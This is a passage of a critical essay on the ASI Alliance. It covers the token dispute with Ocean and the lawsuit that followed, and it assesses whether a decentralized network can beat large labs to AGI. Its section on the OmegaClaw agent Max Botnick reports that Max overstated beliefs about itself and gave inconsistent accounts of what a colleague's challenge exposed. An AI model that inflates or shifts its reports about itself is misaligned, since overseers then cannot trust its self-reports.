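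The bigger dispute was over hundreds of millions of OCEAN tokens that Ocean had set aside in 2023 for "community incentives". ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* traces what happened to the tokens, relying partly on Ocean's own account. They belonged to oceanDAO. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group meant to govern itself through votes on a blockchain. In June 2025 oceanDAO moved its assets to a new Cayman Islands company whose only director was Pon. On July 1 the group converted 661 million OCEAN into FET.

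At the fixed exchange rate, that comes to about 286 million FET. Unchained reported that the blockchain analysts at Bubblemaps reached the same figure and found that nearly 270 million of these tokens had gone to the Binance exchange or a private trading firm by October 14. Fetch.ai's later lawsuit alleges the sale of about 263 million. These counts refer to tokens converted, moved and allegedly sold, so they don't necessarily conflict. The dollar amounts are harder to reconcile, since Unchained values the transferred tokens at $120 million, while Ocean said the Cayman company had raised about $22.4 million.

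Token ownership could also become concentrated. A small group held the keys to the 286 million FET, more than the 247 million that had carried Fetch.ai's first merger vote. The alliance asked who had chosen these keyholders and which community vote had authorized the conversion. Ocean had already said that oceanDAO was separate from its foundation and not under its control.

The alliance's own conduct raises a similar question. In March 2024 the founders told OCEAN holders that they could swap their tokens for FET at a fixed rate with no deadline, even ten years later. After Ocean left, the alliance's board suspended the exchange on its own authority while it sought legal advice. By Ocean's count, 37,334 addresses still held about 270 million OCEAN. The board also asked its lawyers whether the wider community could decide what to do with the 110 million FET not yet exchanged, including whether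 to destroy them. Such a vote could let a majority destroy tokens that the founders had promised to a minority.

Fetch.ai and three token holders sued Ocean's foundation, the Cayman company, oceanDAO and three co-founders (Pon, McConaghy and Christina Pon) in a federal court in New York on November 4, 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*. The plaintiffs accused the defendants of misleading the community about oceanDAO's independence. Ocean denied the claims and called the suit a social media stunt, TodayOnChain reports.

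BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet*, a blog post by a company that sells blockchain services, says the case settled in early 2026 and Ocean returned the tokens. The post cites no court document or statement from either side, so the settlement is unconfirmed. The case was still active in late February, when the defendants asked the court to dismiss it, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*.

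They argued that a court in Manhattan has no jurisdiction over founders in Romania and Germany, or over a decentralized organization. Adams's former employers in banking could not have told a regulator that they had no home jurisdiction. If courts accept the jurisdiction argument, members of a decentralized organization could find it very hard to get their money back when its leaders ignore them.

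## The claim that an open network can win the race, 2025 to 2026

Even a perfectly governed network would protect nobody if a closed company built AGI first. The company would have the power Adams fears, and the network's members would govern only a weaker system. Goertzel expects the leader to pull ahead quickly. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that he thinks a human-level AGI would become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months, partly by rewriting its own software. If so, a network that finished a year late might never catch up.

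Adams has long said that the network can reach AGI first. In March 2024 she called competitors "years behind us". In 2025 she told TechRound that the alliance had the tools, talent and resources "to win the AGI race". Late that year she told Waters that she had gone "from belief to conviction" only in 2025. She discussed the subject with the host Henri Arslanian in February 2026, and the episode notes for The Future of Money's *Are World Models the Future of AI?* (2026) list a discussion of why decentralized AGI "may beat" Big Tech.

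In October 2025, however, Adams said in The Cryptonomist's *decentralized AI will look more like an open marketplace* that the race "doesn't have to be winner-takes-all". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her case. If a company's AGI and a community's AGI can exist side by side, it matters much less who builds one first, and her warning about owners is somewhat weaker. But if the first AGI gives its owner overwhelming power, the race is winner-takes-all.

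### Tenfold a year

Adams told Waters that AI's capabilities grow roughly tenfold every year, so they would grow a thousandfold in three years. She argued that a company that builds AI by "hiring teams, setting budgets, managing complex legacy systems" can't keep up with that pace, but that tens of thousands of developers on a shared blockchain can, because their systems learn from one another and improve together.

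Adams didn't say what she was measuring, but her rate now fits one well-known measure. METR tracks AI models' "time horizons", the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. In March 2025 METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every seven months, or slightly more than tripling each year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is almost exactly a tenfold increase each year. The best public models now reach 27 hours on METR's new tasks. Another thousandfold increase would bring them to 27,000 hours, more than 13 years of full-time work. METR's tasks are mostly software, so this isn't a measure of intelligence in general.

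But closed companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI built the leading models in this trend, so they are producing the growth that Adams says they can't keep up with.

Adams is right that large organizations are often slow to hire and to change direction, but AI is making that matter less. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A company that can set 10,000 agents to work on one problem has some of the advantage she expects from a crowd of developers, without having to persuade anyone to join.

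### A different kind of AI

A poorer competitor could still win if the leaders have taken the wrong technical route. SingularityNET is betting that they have, and that AGI needs neuro-symbolic AI. In a pharmacy system that checks prescriptions, for example, a neural network could read a doctor's note and pick out the names of two drugs. The symbolic part could then find a stored rule against combining them, issue a warning, and show which rule it used.

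OpenCog Hyperon is SingularityNET's framework for building such systems. Its central component, Atomspace, stores knowledge as items and the links between them, such as "aspirin thins blood". Neural networks, logic programs and evolutionary methods (which produce many variants of a program and keep the best) can all work on the same store. Mitchell (2025), in *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development*, reported the release of an alpha version in November 2025.

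Developers write Hyperon programs in MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk. In *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"*, Goertzel (2021) describes it as a very general language in which programmers can create more specialized ones. A MeTTa program looks for patterns and replaces or extends them. Given the rule "if X and Y both thin blood, warn against taking X with Y", it would find aspirin and warfarin in the store and add the warning. Programs can be stored alongside the facts, so one program can inspect and change another, or itself.

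ASI:Chain is the planned blockchain for running these programs on many people's machines. Its smart contracts, programs like the marketplace's escrow contract, would use MeTTa. In DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel said that MeTTa contracts could explore alternatives before committing to one, which would let software agents negotiate or weigh evidence. An ordinary lending contract might release money whenever a borrower puts up enough security, but a MeTTa contract could let agents negotiate the interest rate first.

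The remaining piece, ASI:Cloud, already operates. It rents out processors and access to open AI models, and customers pay for what they use.

### Are neural networks running out of steam?

Goertzel bases his case for this route on the limits of large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He told Shapira that they are poor at memory, creativity and tying their reasoning to observed reality, and that they stop learning once training ends because developers freeze their weights. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he adds that ten times the training computation now only about doubles benchmark performance, and that reasoning over long horizons "is improving slowly".

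Adams says the network will win because AI is improving tenfold a year, but Goertzel says it will win because the leading kind of AI is slowing down. Both could be true if most of the progress came from outside large language models, but those models are at the core of the systems METR tests. METR's results also contradict the claim about long tasks fairly directly.

Mathematics is a hard test of reasoning, and the 2026 results count against the bet too. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The figure appears in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads. It's hard to maintain that systems built around neural networks can't reason or produce anything new when they solve problems that had defeated mathematicians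 for decades.

In reply, Goertzel makes the good point that these systems are no longer just neural networks. He pointed out to Shapira that companies get their mathematical results by connecting a language model to a formal verifier, a program that checks each step of a proof by strict logical rules. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with such a check. Goertzel also described the code around Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, as 600,000 lines of "neural-symbolic hackery".

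So the neuro-symbolic idea may well be right. But anyone can use it, and the companies are already doing so with far larger models.

### What Hyperon can do so far

In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes OmegaClaw as the first Hyperon product that ordinary people can easily talk to. A standard large language model handles the conversation, and Atomspace stores a lasting memory of what the agent has done and heard. Goertzel's main example is a 2026 conversation with Max Botnick, the first OmegaClaw agent.

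Goertzel had used several language models to help write a mathematical paper about when honesty benefits an intelligent agent. Max objected that the argument depended on an agent being able to detect its own dishonesty. In an earlier exercise, Max had listed seven beliefs about itself as honestly as it could, and a colleague's challenges showed that five were inflated. Goertzel agreed and revised the paper to require regular checks that don't rely on the agent noticing a problem.

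The objection is good, but a single conversation is weak evidence for Hyperon. Max also changed its account, first reporting that the colleague's challenge had exposed all five inflated beliefs and later that the colleague had caught two. Goertzel's subtitle describes Max as reprogramming itself, but Max told him that the new checks weren't running in its main loop.

A language model without Hyperon can also find gaps in a paper. Goertzel's post doesn't compare the same language model on the same tasks with and without Hyperon, so it doesn't show what Hyperon adds. He acknowledges that Max is "definitely not human-level AGI yet". He told Shapira that the improvement doesn't necessarily show up on benchmarks, and that ChatGPT wasn't the best on any benchmark when it came out either. That's fair, but millions of people could judge ChatGPT for themselves within weeks of its release.

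### Money and machines

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, or about $600 million a day, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. For comparison, Shapira put the market value of the alliance's token at $541 million in mid-2026.

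Adams told Waters that ASI:Cloud is around 70% cheaper than services such as Amazon's. If that is true of all its prices, a customer gets about 3.3 times as much computing for the same money. That would help a start-up a lot, but it would do little to close a gap of this size. Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)* puts the number of users at just over 1,000 in late 2025.

Goertzel told Shapira that open source is "the only way we can beat big tech". He doesn't plan to outspend the companies, but said he wants software that pools the processors in people's phones and laptops, and a developer community like the one behind Linux.

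Training a large model on such machines is difficult because they have to keep exchanging results. In the usual method, many processors each work on part of the data, then share their corrections to the model before taking the next of many thousands of steps. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is 20 gigabytes. Sending it takes 0.4 seconds over a data-center link of 400 gigabits per second, but about 27 minutes over a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

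In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced this problem by letting each group of processors train on its own for hundreds of steps before sharing anything. If the machines in the example share results every 500 steps, the average delay falls to about three seconds per step. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines on three continents.

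INTELLECT-1 is good evidence for Adams, because it showed that separate owners can pool their computers to train a language model from scratch. But it was small. Prime Intellect trained it on about a trillion words and word fragments, while Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion that same year. Multiplying parameters by text gives a rough measure of computation, by which Meta's run was about 600 times larger. INTELLECT-1's contributors also used data-center servers, which are much more powerful than phones. And since the method came from Google, the companies can also use it to combine data centers that are far apart.

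### Where a crowd could have the edge

Adams's argument is stronger if AGI comes from combining many separate parts rather than from one enormous training run. Volunteers can't build a frontier language model piece by piece at home, but one could write a new reasoning module for Hyperon on a laptop, and others could test it the same day. Linux grew in much the same way.

This would still require a large community, which Goertzel's earlier OpenCog failed to attract. As a sign of scale, Adams told Waters that more than two million agents were running on the alliance's platform. Hayes's *Beyond the Token Merger* describes an early-2026 audit by Robin Dey and Panyanon Viradecha that casts doubt on such figures. Fetch.ai was advertising 2.7 to 3 million agents, but the auditors found only about 36,000 active ones in the network's register, little more than 1% of that number. The advertised figure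 seems to include every agent listed on the marketplace, active or not.

Goertzel has also started to seek support outside the network. He told Shapira that the work needs "a lot more compute" and more people, and that he is launching OpenBGI, which will combine a company with a non-profit. The company would sell AI services to businesses, perhaps for $500 a month per subscription, and run them largely on ASI:Chain. He says OpenAI should have been set up this way, with agreements that prevent the business from displacing the non-profit. The plan is a sensible way to raise money, but it makes the project look more like the companies it competes with.

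### Open models from companies

Open AI models are already competitive, though mostly because companies choose to publish them. According to Sebastian Raschka in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3, 2026. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. That gap is surprisingly small given the difference in spending, and it supports Adams's belief that Big Tech can't keep AI to itself.

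Moonshot's model doesn't support Adams's belief in community control. Moonshot decided what to train it on, what to filter out and when to publish it, without a community vote. A company can also decide to stop releasing weights. In mid-November 2026 Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

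The alliance depends on companies' decisions to publish their models. According to Datawallet, the models on ASI:Cloud include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, as well as the alliance's own ASI-1 Mini. If companies stopped, the network would have to train replacements itself or fall further behind.

A group of organizations could also build open models together without a token. The AI Alliance, which is separate from the ASI Alliance, launched Project Tapestry for this purpose in April 2026 and completed its first milestone on September 1.

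### Missed dates

ASI:Chain, which is meant to connect the alliance's technology, is behind schedule. The alliance's forum post *What's the timeline from DevNet to TestNet and Mainnet?* describes three stages: developers first try the software on a DevNet, a TestNet then adds features such as staking, and the MainNet is the full public launch. Adams told Waters in late 2025 that the DevNet was live and that she was aiming for a TestNet by the end of the year and a MainNet in the first half of 2026.

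Neither happened on time. In April 2026 the roadmap on the ASI Alliance's *ASI:Chain* page still listed the first TestNet as in progress and every part of the MainNet as not started. Hayes reported on July 31 that the project was still at the DevNet stage. By then Goertzel had told Shapira to expect a launch around the end of 2026.

A six-month delay matters more in this race than in most fields. At Adams's own rate of tenfold a year, competitors become about three times as capable in that time.

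In April the alliance hadn't started on the section of the blockchain meant for Hyperon, or on the connection to ASI:Cloud. When a developer named Sandra asked on the Hyperon forum whether the alpha version could run on the DevNet, the quick answer was "not yet". "Democratic governance mechanisms" were planned for the second phase of the MainNet, after the public launch, so people would be using the network before they had the vote that Adams's case depends on.

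### Has someone already won?

In October 2025 Adams expected AGI within one to three years. Goertzel had given the same range at a conference in Toronto earlier that year, according to Cointelegraph's *'In '93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized'*. In 2026 he told Shapira that 2029 was a good estimate, though AGI could arrive in 2027 or slip to around 2032. The 2029 estimate is later than the range he gave in Toronto, which ended in 2028.

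Some competitors think they have already reached AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society replied that neither man had defined AGI or given a test for it.

The society checked Astra's results against many tests that researchers have proposed. One was ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, another of the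 tests.

The society also noted that a different, more capable OpenAI model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof doesn't show what Astra itself can do. That distinction is reasonable when judging a single product, but it does little to help Adams's case, because it means OpenAI has a stronger system that it hasn't released.
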